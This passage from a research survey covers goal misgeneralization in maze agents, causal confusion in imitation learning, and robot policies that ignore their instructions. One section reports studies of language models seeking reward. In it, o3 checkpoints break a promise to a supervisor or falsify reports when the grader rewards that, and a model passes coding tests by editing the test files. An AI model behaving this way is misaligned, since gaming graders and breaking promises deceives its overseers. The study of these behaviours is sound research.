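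The methods also fail if the training distribution has no distinguishing levels and the edits can't create any, because the adversary then has none to choose. Even when there were some, every method except the strongest combination stopped working if the share of distinguishing levels was too low. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested one agent per training setting on 122 positions of the cheese in the same maze, and found that some agents that did well overall still failed at certain positions.

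All of this assumes that designers can build the relevant situations and that the reward is correct in them. Building the situations is easy in a gridworld. The reward is less certain to be correct outside games, because designers tend to check it in the situations they expect, while a regret-maximizing adversary searches for situations they didn't expect. If the reward is wrong in those situations, the method will train the agent to pursue the wrong goal.

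The extra search also slows training. Training on the simpler mazes took about 80 minutes with the regret-based methods and about 40 minutes without them, because the adversary has to evaluate many levels by running the policy on each one.

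## Which of two equally good cues an agent follows

An adversary that maximizes regret can correct a wrong goal only if the agent gets less reward by pursuing that goal in some level. Langosco and colleagues also ran an experiment in which no training level met this condition. They replaced the cheese in the maze game with a yellow line and put it in random places, so an agent earned the same reward in every level whether its goal was to reach the yellow object or the line. In the test, each maze contained a yellow gem and a red line, and the agents went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102).

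Unlike in the test with the cheese, neither object here is correct. The designer may have wanted the agents to seek lines, but nothing in training reflected that, so the agents' choice depends entirely on their biases. Later experiments show that the 89% figure depends a lot on which objects and colours the researchers chose, so it is weaker evidence of a bias toward colour than it looks.

### Colour channels and random seeds

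Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out where the preference came from. They first noticed that the two objects were not equally visible. The game shrinks its picture from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64 pixels before the agent receives it, which made lines disappear about 50% of the time and gems about 20% of the time. If these disappearances are independent, an agent with no preference, which picks at random when it sees both objects or neither, would go to the gem in

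0.5 × 0.8 + ½ × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 65%

of mazes. Visibility may therefore explain part of the 89%, but not all of it.

They redrew both objects so that the agent could always see them, used pure colours, and reduced the mazes to 5 × 5 squares without dead ends. This cut the training time for one agent from 40 hours to 40 minutes. They then trained 100 agents on the yellow line, varying only the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the training mazes.

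Most of these agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as before, though several had no preference. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents went to the line while others still went to the gem, even though all of them had been trained with the same procedure.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek's proposed explanation is that the agents don't see yellow as a single colour. The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light. Yellow is red and green together, so an agent can find a yellow line in either the red grid or the green grid, and training gives it no reason to prefer one. An agent that uses only the green grid can detect the yellow gem but not the red line, so it goes to the gem. This looks like a preference for yellow, although the agent can't tell yellow from green.

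A further test used 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds. When choosing between a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's preference between these two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line, so the colour channel explains much of that preference but not all of it. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had also learned something about shape. The agents that chose a green line over a yellow gem probably had too, because the two objects are equally bright in the green channel.

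Another 512 agents trained on a white line, which appears in all three grids. When they had to choose between a white gem and a yellow line, only one competent agent strongly preferred the gem. A general bias toward colour should have led many more to do so. An experimenter who trains only a few agents can easily miss behaviour that occurs once in 500 runs.

### Preferences that fit on one scale

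Brown and Young varied the objects more systematically. Their agents moved around 8 × 8 mazes, each containing one goal object. An agent earned 1 for reaching the goal, lost 0.1 for every other step, and had at most 200 steps. The goal was one of 12 objects, each combining a color (black, red or blue) with a shape (cross, plus sign, diamond or ring).

They trained one agent on each of the 12 objects with PPO for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different one of the eight red or black objects. This gave 12 + 12 × 8 = 108 agents. They also trained 190 agents with distractors, objects that have no effect on reward, for a total of 298.

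Each test maze contained two objects. Adding one new colour (green) and two new shapes (a circle and a hollow diamond) gave 4 × 6 = 24 objects and 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair, and Brown and Young recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

These choices could have been inconsistent, for example if an agent preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds, and diamonds to crosses. To find out, the researchers gave each object a score s for each agent, using the Elo system for rating chess players. Up to a change of scale, it predicts that the agent chooses object A over object B with probability

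P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

This is a strong assumption. If an agent chooses A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 in each case, so the odds of A over C must be 9 to 1, or 90%. The formula can't represent circular preferences.

The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent chose more often in each remaining pair. Excluding near-ties, in which the two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, the predictions were correct for 89.73% of those pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. So for most agents, 24 scores summarize 276 comparisons well.

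### What the first goal leaves behind

To measure the influence of a single feature, Brown and Young averaged an agent's scores over all objects with that feature. Crosses had the strongest influence, which fits the general advantage of shape over colour. Black had the weakest, probably because the maze walls were also black. For an agent looking for a black ring, colour was therefore a worse cue than shape.

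Preferences also varied with the training object, which the average does not show. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

Agents trained in two stages generally kept preferences from the first stage. One that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds at the end. One would expect this if training changes only what the new task requires, because the second stage contained no blue objects or diamonds, so a preference for them did not reduce the agent's reward.

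If the two goals shared a feature, learning the first also interfered with learning about the second. An agent that first learned to find another red object and then trained on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. This is probably because an agent already heading for red objects can find a red cross from the start, so it has little left to learn. The learning curves fit this explanation, since performance often dropped when the goal changed but did not drop in some sequences where the goals shared a feature.

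Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". A rat that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because the light already predicts the food.

The order of training matters when the goals share a feature. Agents often valued crosses much less if the cross was the second goal than if it was the first. When the goals shared no features, Brown and Young found no strong effect of order.

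### Predicting preferences from the training history

Their method for predicting these preferences is called latent policy gradients. It simulates the training of a tiny model with ten adjustable numbers, in place of a network with 4.8 million weights. It works as follows:

1. It describes each object by a list φ of ten entries, one for each colour and shape. An entry is 1 if the object has that feature and 0 otherwise.
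2. It gives the object a value, v = φ · Sw. Here w is the list of ten adjustable numbers, the "latent variables". The matrix S describes how easily the network learns about each feature and how learning about one feature affects the others.
3. It turns values into choices. In a maze with objects a and b, the probability of reaching a first is e^(v_a) / (1 + e^(v_a) + e^(v_b)), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
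4. It simulates each training stage by adjusting w in 100 small steps to increase J = p + τh(p), where p is the probability of reaching the goal. The term h(p) is the entropy of that outcome, which is largest at p = ½, so it keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. A second stage starts with the w that the first one produced.
5. It compares the predicted choices with the real ones and adjusts S, τ and the starting value of w to reduce the error. All agents share these 57 fitted numbers, so only the training history distinguishes one prediction from another.

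For a stage without a distractor, the gradient is

∇J = (1 − τv) · p(1 − p) · Sᵀφ

It reaches zero when v = 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so training raises the value of any goal to about 1.43, and at that value the simulated agent reaches the goal 81% of the time. The last factor, Sᵀφ, determines how much of the increase goes to the goal's colour and how much to its shape. The fitted learning rates (the diagonal entries of SSᵀ) are 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for plus signs and rings, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black.

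A simplified calculation shows how this produces the effects of training order. Suppose all values start at zero and learning about one feature doesn't affect the others. Training on a red cross then divides 1.43 between red and cross in the ratio 4.5 to 8.9, so red gets 0.48 and cross gets 0.95.

If the agent has already trained on a red diamond, red starts at 0.81. The agent therefore already values a red cross at 0.81, and training has to add only 0.63. Crosses get 8.9 / 13.4 of the 0.63, or 0.42. The table gives the results for four training histories.

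| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 0.81 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.42 |

These numbers match the real agents' behavior. Red outweighs diamond but not cross, the first shape keeps its value in the second stage, and crosses are worth less than half as much if they come second. In this simplified version, the order would make no difference if the goals had no feature in common.

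### How good the predictions are

Brown and Young compared the method with simpler alternatives, measuring error as the KL divergence between predicted and observed choices. For the right-hand column, they fitted the shared numbers only to agents trained in one stage, then predicted the choices of agents trained in two.

| Method | Error, all agents | Error, two-stage agents predicted from one-stage agents |
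|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| The same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| The same, without effects between features | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| The same, using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

If colour and shape contribute separately to an object's value, the lowest possible error is 0.125, and reaching it requires fitting 2,980 numbers directly to the agents' choices. The method achieves about 89% of the reduction in error between uniform guessing and that limit. It did almost as well on training histories it had not been fitted to, with an error of 0.153.

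Ignoring the first stage makes the predictions much worse, but ignoring the order of the stages hardly affects them when the method is fitted to all agents. So although order can have a large effect for two goals that share a feature, it accounts for little of the overall variation.

The designer has to list the relevant features in advance, just as someone has to think of a variable before intervening on it. A designer who hadn't thought of colour would get no warning about it. The method also assumes that the values of colour and shape add together, which is reasonable for these objects but may not be for more complicated goals.

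Each training history also has only one agent. Brown and Young argue that the large number of similar histories makes up for this, which is probably true for the averages. It's still a concern for individual agents, since Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone can change an agent's preference. The agent that preferred red to diamonds may have done so partly by luck, although the fitted learning rates also favor red.

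### Why colour won in one maze and shape in another

The 2022 and 2026 experiments compared different things, so their results do not necessarily contradict each other. In the 2022 test, the agent chose a yellow gem over a red line. Yellow uses the red and green channels, but red uses only the red channel, so an agent that looked for the line in the green channel could not see the red line. Brown and Young's tests did not have this overlap because they used red, blue and green, which each occupy a single channel.

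Their shapes were also easier to distinguish. Each object filled 16 × 16 pixels, while in the original maze game the whole image was 64 × 64 pixels and lines often vanished. "Line or gem" is only one pair of shapes. Based on the fitted learning rates, a cross should outweigh any colour in the 2026 experiment, but red or blue should outweigh a diamond.

The two studies also used different network architectures, and no experiment has trained both networks on the same objects. Neither study establishes whether agents generally follow colour or shape.

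### A grader and a developer who want different things

Language models can also learn from two cues that agree throughout training, and which one they follow has more serious consequences. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores the model's output, for example by running tests on its code. Developers design the grader to reward what they want, and as long as they succeed, "do what the developers intend" and "do what the grader rewards" lead to the same output.

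Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two cues by changing what a model believes the grader rewards and measuring how its behaviour changes. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on that belief.

They take two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then write code. If r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which they use comprehensions, the measure is

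gap = ln(r₁ / (1 − r₁)) − ln(r₂ / (1 − r₂))

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents have to describe the two parties as having conflicting preferences. When they described only one party's preference, models tended to infer that the others agreed, so the results did not show whom a model was trying to please. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model might recognize the prompt as a test. The documents never describe an AI system acting on these preferences, because the model might then just imitate it.

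To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In nearly every comparison, the gap favoured the party the version was trained to please. The exceptions came from the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The original model already favoured the grader, so the training may have been too weak to reverse that preference.

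They then tested four checkpoints (saved versions) from one training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early to the late checkpoint. This happened whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, European Union law. Gaps between pairs of parties that didn't include the grader changed much less. The increase was clear on short Python problems but uncertain in some other tasks.

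In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it learned from any documents, so the documents didn't make it much more dishonest. The big change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty, even though its developers supposedly wanted the opposite. The results were similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify a report.

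Training that rewards cheating also made models more responsive to the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that passed coding tests by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, this version's use of comprehensions differed by an average of 86 percentage points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the same kind of training raised the difference only from 2 to 15 points.

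The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one family of models, and it may not hold for others. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues, who needed many attempts to get their documents to work reliably, warn that a negative result on a new model might only mean that the documents failed to change its behaviour.

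### Causing reward and being intended

In the key and door tasks, the designer wants the agent to follow the variable that causes reward. With a grader, the agent is meant to follow the developers' wishes instead, but the grader's judgement is the reward and is therefore a causal feature in the strictest sense. If an experimenter changes what the grader rewards, a different action earns the most reward, even if the developers' wishes stay the same. The reward for each action doesn't change if only the developers' wishes do.

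What developers want affects the reward only through the grader they built. A model that follows the grader when the two conflict has therefore learned the causal structure of its training correctly, but its developers don't want this behavior. The grader causes the reward and is still only a proxy for what they want. Testing whether a feature causes reward doesn't show whether the designer intended the agent to follow it, or the reverse.

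This also rules out the remedy that worked for the coin, which was to add levels where following the proxy earned less. When the grader and the developers disagree, the model earns more by following the grader, so adding such cases to training would strengthen the unwanted behaviour. Correcting the grader first would remove the disagreement. Højmark and colleagues likewise note that training cannot penalize a reward-seeking model that correctly anticipates the grader.

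A model can also earn high reward without representing a grader. The CoinRun agent ran to the right because doing so had earned reward, and nothing suggests that its network represented how that reward was calculated. The question for language models is when a general strategy of pleasing the grader replaces such habits.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. This is plausible because if 10,000 training episodes are spread over 100 environments, a habit that earns reward in only one environment can be reinforced in about 100 episodes, while a strategy of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all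 10,000.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which sufficiently diverse training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare beforehand. The rarer it is at first, the more diversity this takes. The boundary between where reward-seeking becomes dominant and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot of initial rarity and training diversity.

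If the prediction is right, variety in the training environments has two opposite effects. It removes narrow proxies, such as the corner of a maze or the right end of a level, because following them stops earning reward. But it makes the grader a relatively better cue, since the grader is the only thing all the environments share. The o3 results don't test this, because the later checkpoints differ from the earlier ones in amount of training, and Højmark and colleagues did not vary the diversity of training while keeping the amount fixed.

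## Imitating an expert and copying the wrong cue

Nearly all the agents described so far learned from reward. Many robots and driving systems instead learn by imitating recordings of an expert doing the task. In the simplest method, behavioural cloning, a network learns to predict the expert's action from the observation at each recorded moment. This is ordinary supervised learning, and the network never has to act during training.

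A reinforcement learning agent that relies on a bad cue may crash in training and lose reward. Behavioural cloning lacks this safeguard because it trains the network only to predict the expert's actions in situations the expert reached. Once the network takes control, its own actions determine which situations it reaches next, and a cue that predicted the expert's actions may become useless.

### A brake light that predicts braking

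De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of two networks trained to drive from the same recordings. One is given images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other is given the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the expert's actions accurately, but the network whose images include the light drives badly, because it brakes only when the light is already on.

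The light is an effect of braking, but it predicts the expert's next action because a driver who is braking now will usually still be braking a fraction of a second later. When a policy relies on correlates of the right action instead of its causes, De Haan and colleagues call the failure causal misidentification, or causal confusion. The expert's behaviour creates the correlation, much as the agent's own policy did in Key2Door.

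Such a cue can predict the expert's actions well in recordings and still fail on the road. Suppose a hypothetical recording has 1,000 frames, and the expert brakes for ten pedestrians, for 20 frames each time. The rule "do what the expert did in the last frame" is wrong only when the expert starts or stops braking, which happens in 20 frames (2%). A rule that brakes for pedestrians but misjudges 3% of frames at random has a higher error rate on the recording. On the road, the pedestrian rule makes brief mistakes and recovers, but the copying rule never starts to brake, because it repeats its own last action, which was never braking.

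In this recording, the expert brakes in 95% of the frames that follow a braking frame, so P(brake | light on) is 0.95. If someone switched the light on by hand at random moments, the expert would still brake only for pedestrians, so P(brake | do(light on)) is 0.2, the overall frequency of braking.

### More information and worse results

De Haan and colleagues created this situation in five standard tasks. These were MountainCar, where a car must rock back and forth to get up a hill, Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot must hop forward, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained an expert for each task by reinforcement learning and recorded its play. Then they trained two networks with the same architecture on the same recordings, but gave only one of them the expert's previous action. In MountainCar and Hopper, that network received the action as an extra number, and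 the other received random noise in its place. In the Atari games, the action appeared as a digit on the first network's screen, and the other network received the unaltered screen.

Both networks reached almost zero validation loss (prediction error on recordings they hadn't trained on). But the networks that saw the previous action earned less reward when they played, and they needed many more recordings to match the others or never matched them. In Pong, the extra digit lowered both the validation loss and the reward in play, so a designer who chose between the two networks by validation loss would pick the worse player.

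Wang and colleagues had found the same pattern in a realistic driving simulation, with networks that did or did not see the car's recent path. De Haan and colleagues reproduce their figures:

| Input | Validation perplexity (lower is better) | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

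The collision counts alone would be weak evidence because they vary so much, but all three driving measures got worse while prediction improved. The comparison doesn't show which part of the history made the driving worse. The recent path reveals the car's speed and past steering, so copying is a plausible explanation.

One common form of this failure is the inertia problem, in which a driving policy given the car's speed as input learns that a stopped car stays stopped, so the car may never set off again. Another is the copycat problem, in which a policy given past observations infers its own last action and repeats it.

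Statistical tests on the recordings may not reveal which variable is spurious. In MountainCar, the previous action, which was spurious, shared 0.654 bits of information with the expert's next action. This was more than one of the two variables the expert actually used, which shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits. A standard test measures how much information a variable adds once the previous state and action are known. All three variables scored below 0.03 bits on this test because the car's previous state and action fully determine its current state, so the test would wrongly indicate that the expert used none of them.

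### Masks and targeted interventions

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose is to train a network that can work with any subset of the features, and then find out which subset works best. A mask G is a list of zeros and ones, one for each feature in the observation X. The policy for a given mask is

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so every feature with a 0 disappears. During training, the program draws masks at random, and the network f learns to predict the expert from whatever features remain. It also receives the mask, so it can tell a hidden feature from one whose value is zero.

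With n features there are 2ⁿ masks, which is already more than a billion for n = 30. To avoid trying them all, the search assumes that each feature raises or lowers a mask's score by a fixed amount, so it has only n weights to estimate. There are two ways to obtain the scores:

- In policy execution, the program runs the policy with a sampled mask for an episode and records the return. It refits the weights after each episode and samples promising masks more often.
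- In expert queries, the program collects situations in which policies with different masks disagree most, asks the expert what to do there, and scores each mask by how well its policy agrees with the answers.

On MountainCar and Hopper, both searches found the correct mask. After tens of episodes, policy execution came close to the results obtained without the previous action. DAgger, an established method that repeatedly asks the expert to label situations the learner reaches, needed hundreds of queries to achieve similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. On the Atari games, policy execution matched the networks trained without the digit in Pong and UpNDown and improved on the confused network in Enduro, but expert queries did not work. De Haan and colleagues attribute the failure of expert queries to agreement with the expert being an imperfect substitute for reward.

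The successful Atari results therefore depended on returns, which behavioural cloning does not use. Choosing a mask by its return is a small reinforcement learning problem, and de Haan and colleagues show that their search is a simple case of an existing reinforcement learning method. The search needs much less experience than learning the whole task from reward, because the network has already learned from the recordings how to act under each mask.

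The method also assumes that the features are already separated. To test this, de Haan and colleagues applied a fixed random rotation to the three numbers in the MountainCar observation, so that each new number mixed position, speed and previous action. No mask could then remove the previous action without also removing useful information. The average reward fell from −137 to −145 with policy execution and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. For the Atari games, they trained a separate network to compress each image into 30 or 50 features. In Pong, this network separated the features well enough that the search discarded the digit and kept the ball and paddles.

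Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) choose which features to mask without using rewards or querying the expert in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*. They set the starting state at random and record what the expert does next. An observed feature stays unmasked only if some part of the starting state is statistically related both to that feature and to the expert's actions shortly afterwards. At the start of a drive, the brake light doesn't yet reflect earlier braking, so it isn't yet linked to the road situation. They prove that under certain conditions, including that the expert isn't misled by spurious features, the method never masks a feature the expert uses. This method also needs features that are already separated. They tested it on two simple control tasks.

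### Causal error or covariate shift

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute the diagnosis. They attribute these failures to covariate shift, a difference between the distribution of inputs a policy receives in training and in use. The shift comes from feedback, because the policy's actions affect its later inputs. If the car brakes by mistake, its next input includes that braking, so it brakes again and soon reaches situations that the expert never recorded.

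Their argument against a causal explanation is that the experiments contain no hidden common cause. The network sees everything the expert acted on, plus the previous action. For the complete observation s, it follows that

P(a | do(s)) = P(a | s)

Behavioural cloning would therefore recover the expert's policy if it had unlimited recordings covering every observation. Spencer and colleagues conclude that the real problem is too little data, or a network that can't represent the expert's policy.

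This equation is compatible with the brake light example because they concern different quantities. For the light alone, observing gives 0.95 and setting gives 0.2. For the light together with the whole view of the road, observing and setting give the same answer, because the pedestrian already determines what the expert does. On either account, the trained policy tracks a spurious feature, because setting the light by hand would change the policy's action but not which action is best. The accounts differ in what they imply about remedies.

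Spencer and colleagues argue that more recordings of the same kind should be enough if the network can represent the expert's policy. The moments when the expert starts to brake contradict the rule of copying the previous action, and with enough of them a flexible network should learn the exception. If the policy has instead settled on the wrong cause, more data in which the cue still predicts well should help little. De Haan and colleagues found that some networks caught up when given more recordings and others did not. Spencer and colleagues report that repeating such experiments with stronger optimization and different networks produced reasonable results. They also show that cloning from 25 recorded runs scores −107.8 on MountainCar, where the expert scores −99.6, and 3,258 on Hopper, where the expert scores 3,554. But these appear to be the ordinary tasks without the added previous action,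 on which de Haan and colleagues' networks also did well.

Wider coverage should help on both accounts. Recordings in which the expert finds the car braking for no reason and releases the pedal would weaken the link between the light and the next action, and they would also show how to recover. Spencer and colleagues quantify the benefit. Let ε be the policy's error rate on the recordings, T the number of steps, and u the most that one wrong action can cost. If the learner visits no state more than C times as often as the expert, the expected extra cost is at most

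min(T·C·u·ε, T²·ε)

With T = 100, ε = 0.001, u = 1 and C = 5, this limit is 0.5. If the expert never visits some of the states the learner reaches, C is infinite and the limit rises to 10. The same theory suggests reweighting the recordings toward states the learner visits often, which requires a simulator but no further help from the expert.

The clearest difference is in how much the learner must interact with the expert. A learner that has only confused causes needs just enough queries to identify the right features, while one that keeps reaching unfamiliar states has to find out what to do in each of them. The small number of queries needed on MountainCar and Hopper supports the first claim. Spencer and colleagues expect repeated expert corrections to be unavoidable when the network can't represent the expert and the recordings miss important states. Expert queries failed on Atari, which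 shows that a few answers aren't always enough to identify the right features, but not that lack of coverage was the reason.

Both sides agree that a real hidden common cause would be a problem even with unlimited data. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, give the example of airline prices. The expert sets a profit margin, but fluctuating operating costs that neither the expert nor the imitator sees also affect the recorded price. If a_t is the recorded action, h_t the history and u_t the hidden noise, cloning learns

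E[a_t | h_t] = π_h(h_t) + E[u_t | h_t]

Here π_h is the best available imitation of what the expert intended. The last term isn't zero, because the noise also affected the history. Collecting more recordings only makes the estimate of the wrong sum more accurate. The proposed solution separates the two terms by using older history, from before the current noise began to have an effect. This works only if noise at moments far enough apart is independent.

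### Copying as an exact solution

The previous action is a good cue but an imperfect one, since it fails whenever the expert changes course. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, describe a case in which copying is always exact. They keep a pretrained robot policy fixed and let a human operator take over when it goes wrong. A small network learns to add the necessary correction by itself. If a_b is the action the pretrained policy intended and a_h is the operator's action, the target for the correction Δ is

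Δ* = a_h − a_b

It seems natural to show the small network a_b, because that is what it has to correct. But its error is then

Δ − Δ* = (a_b + Δ) − a_h

which is also the error of a policy that tries to predict the operator's whole action with f = a_b + Δ. Guo and colleagues prove that the two problems have the same solutions. The small network can copy a_b with its sign flipped, which cancels the pretrained policy's action, and then has to learn the whole task itself from a few takeovers. More data cannot expose the copying as a mistake, because −a_b really is part of the target.

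In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the pretrained policy succeeded in 57.5% of trials. Success rose to 95% with a correction network that received only the size of the pretrained policy's action, a_b, and fell to 40% when the network received a_b itself. Judging from the percentages, each condition probably had about 40 trials, so the drop from 57.5% to 40% could be chance, but the gap between 40% and 95% is too large for that.

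The theorem doesn't fully explain the failure. Cancelling a_b would do no harm if the small network could learn the operator's policy completely. A network that receives only the images could also, in principle, compute a_b and cancel it, since the pretrained policy computes a_b from the same images. But that is much harder than copying a_b from its input, and this difference in difficulty probably matters more in practice than the equivalence.

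### Background colours and camera angles

In the doctoral thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) tested a spurious cue on a real robot arm. The arm had to pull a book from a shelf, vertically if another book lay on top of it and horizontally if not. The demonstrations contained both motions equally often, but each motion usually came with a particular background colour. In the test, the background was always white, the colour that usually came with the horizontal pull. The robot succeeded in only 44% of 25 trials, often pulling horizontally when another book lay on top and making that book fall.

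Agia's method estimates how much each demonstration contributed to the actions in successful and failed trials. It singled out demonstrations of the horizontal pull against a white background. After training without the worst-scoring demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 84% of trials. Nobody had to specify that colour mattered, but the method did require a record of which trials had failed. Another method trained a classifier to distinguish failed trials from successful ones. It apparently attributed the failures to the stacked book because the book was present whenever the robot failed, although it was the white background that led the robot to choose the wrong motion.

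Camera angle can be a spurious cue, just as background colour can. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a robot on one object filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B, each with its own instruction. When they gave the second instruction from viewpoint A, the robot carried out the first instruction. Large robot datasets make such errors more likely because they combine data from many laboratories, each with its own cameras, rooms and tasks.

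They measure the link between viewpoint and task by mutual information, scaled so that 1 means each fully determines the other. For two equal-sized datasets with no viewpoints or tasks in common, it is

4 / (H + 4)

where H is the total variety of viewpoints and tasks within the two datasets, in bits. With one viewpoint and one task in each, H is 0 and the link is perfect. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each, H is 8 and the value falls to ⅓. This assumes that viewpoint and task vary independently within each dataset. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, success in new combinations fell to zero.

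Adding a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised the real robot's success in the swapped combinations from 20% to 75% and eliminated the observed confusion. The added recordings did not include the swapped combinations. A designer may therefore not need to record every missing combination, as long as some recordings show the same task from different viewpoints.

Feedback from the robot's actions explains little of this, because the robot can choose the wrong task as soon as it sees the scene, before it has acted. The inputs differ from those in training because the experimenter rearranged them, as with the lamp and the lock.

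### Robots that ignore their instructions

Xing and colleagues studied policies including vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. If each scene in the training data comes with only one task, a model can succeed by recognizing the scene without using the instruction.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested this by keeping the scene the same and asking the robot for a different object that it could see and reach. They tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two models that also learn to predict how a scene will change, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. The simulated tasks come from LIBERO, a standard benchmark for robot policies.

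| Policy | Setting | Went for the requested object | Went for the original object | Completed the requested task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% | 11.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% | 0.5% |
| FastWAM | Simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% | 0.0% |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% | 1.3% |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% | 5.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% | 3.3% |

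With the original instructions, all four models succeeded in at least 98% of these simulated tasks. The robots could also handle the requested objects, since every object in the simulation appeared in the training data. Earlier work found similar failures. In *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the model OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the real one on tasks that differed in the object to pick up. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports a model that followed nearly the same path when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters and closed its gripper on empty air when the object was missing.

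The instruction does have some effect. When Jiang and colleagues replaced it with an unrelated sentence, π0.5's success rate on the original task fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on these object tasks, and from 98.0% to 11.7% on a set called LIBERO-Goal. Several tasks in that set share the same scene, so the model can't infer the task from the scene alone. This fits the idea that models learn to use language when they need it to fit the training data.

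Probes identified the requested object from the internal activations of π0.5 and GR00T almost perfectly, even when the robots went for another one. The probes read the part of the network that processes the instruction, which names the object, so their accuracy is less surprising, but it does rule out that the network loses the name at that stage. In π0.5, training on the robot tasks also shifted the middle layers from grouping instructions mainly by object to grouping them mainly by scene. Jiang and colleagues did not alter these activations to see whether the robot's choice changed, so they do not claim that this shift causes the failure.

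Other experiments found that some robots react strongly to wording. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, report that π0.5 always turned on a stove when told to "switch on the stove", but succeeded in only 2% of attempts when the instruction called it a hot plate. Wulff (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found that π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 reacted little to rephrasing or to mentions of objects that weren't there, but strongly to blank instructions and words for directions. The results on rephrasing seem to conflict, but the size of the effect may depend on which words change and which task the robot has learned.

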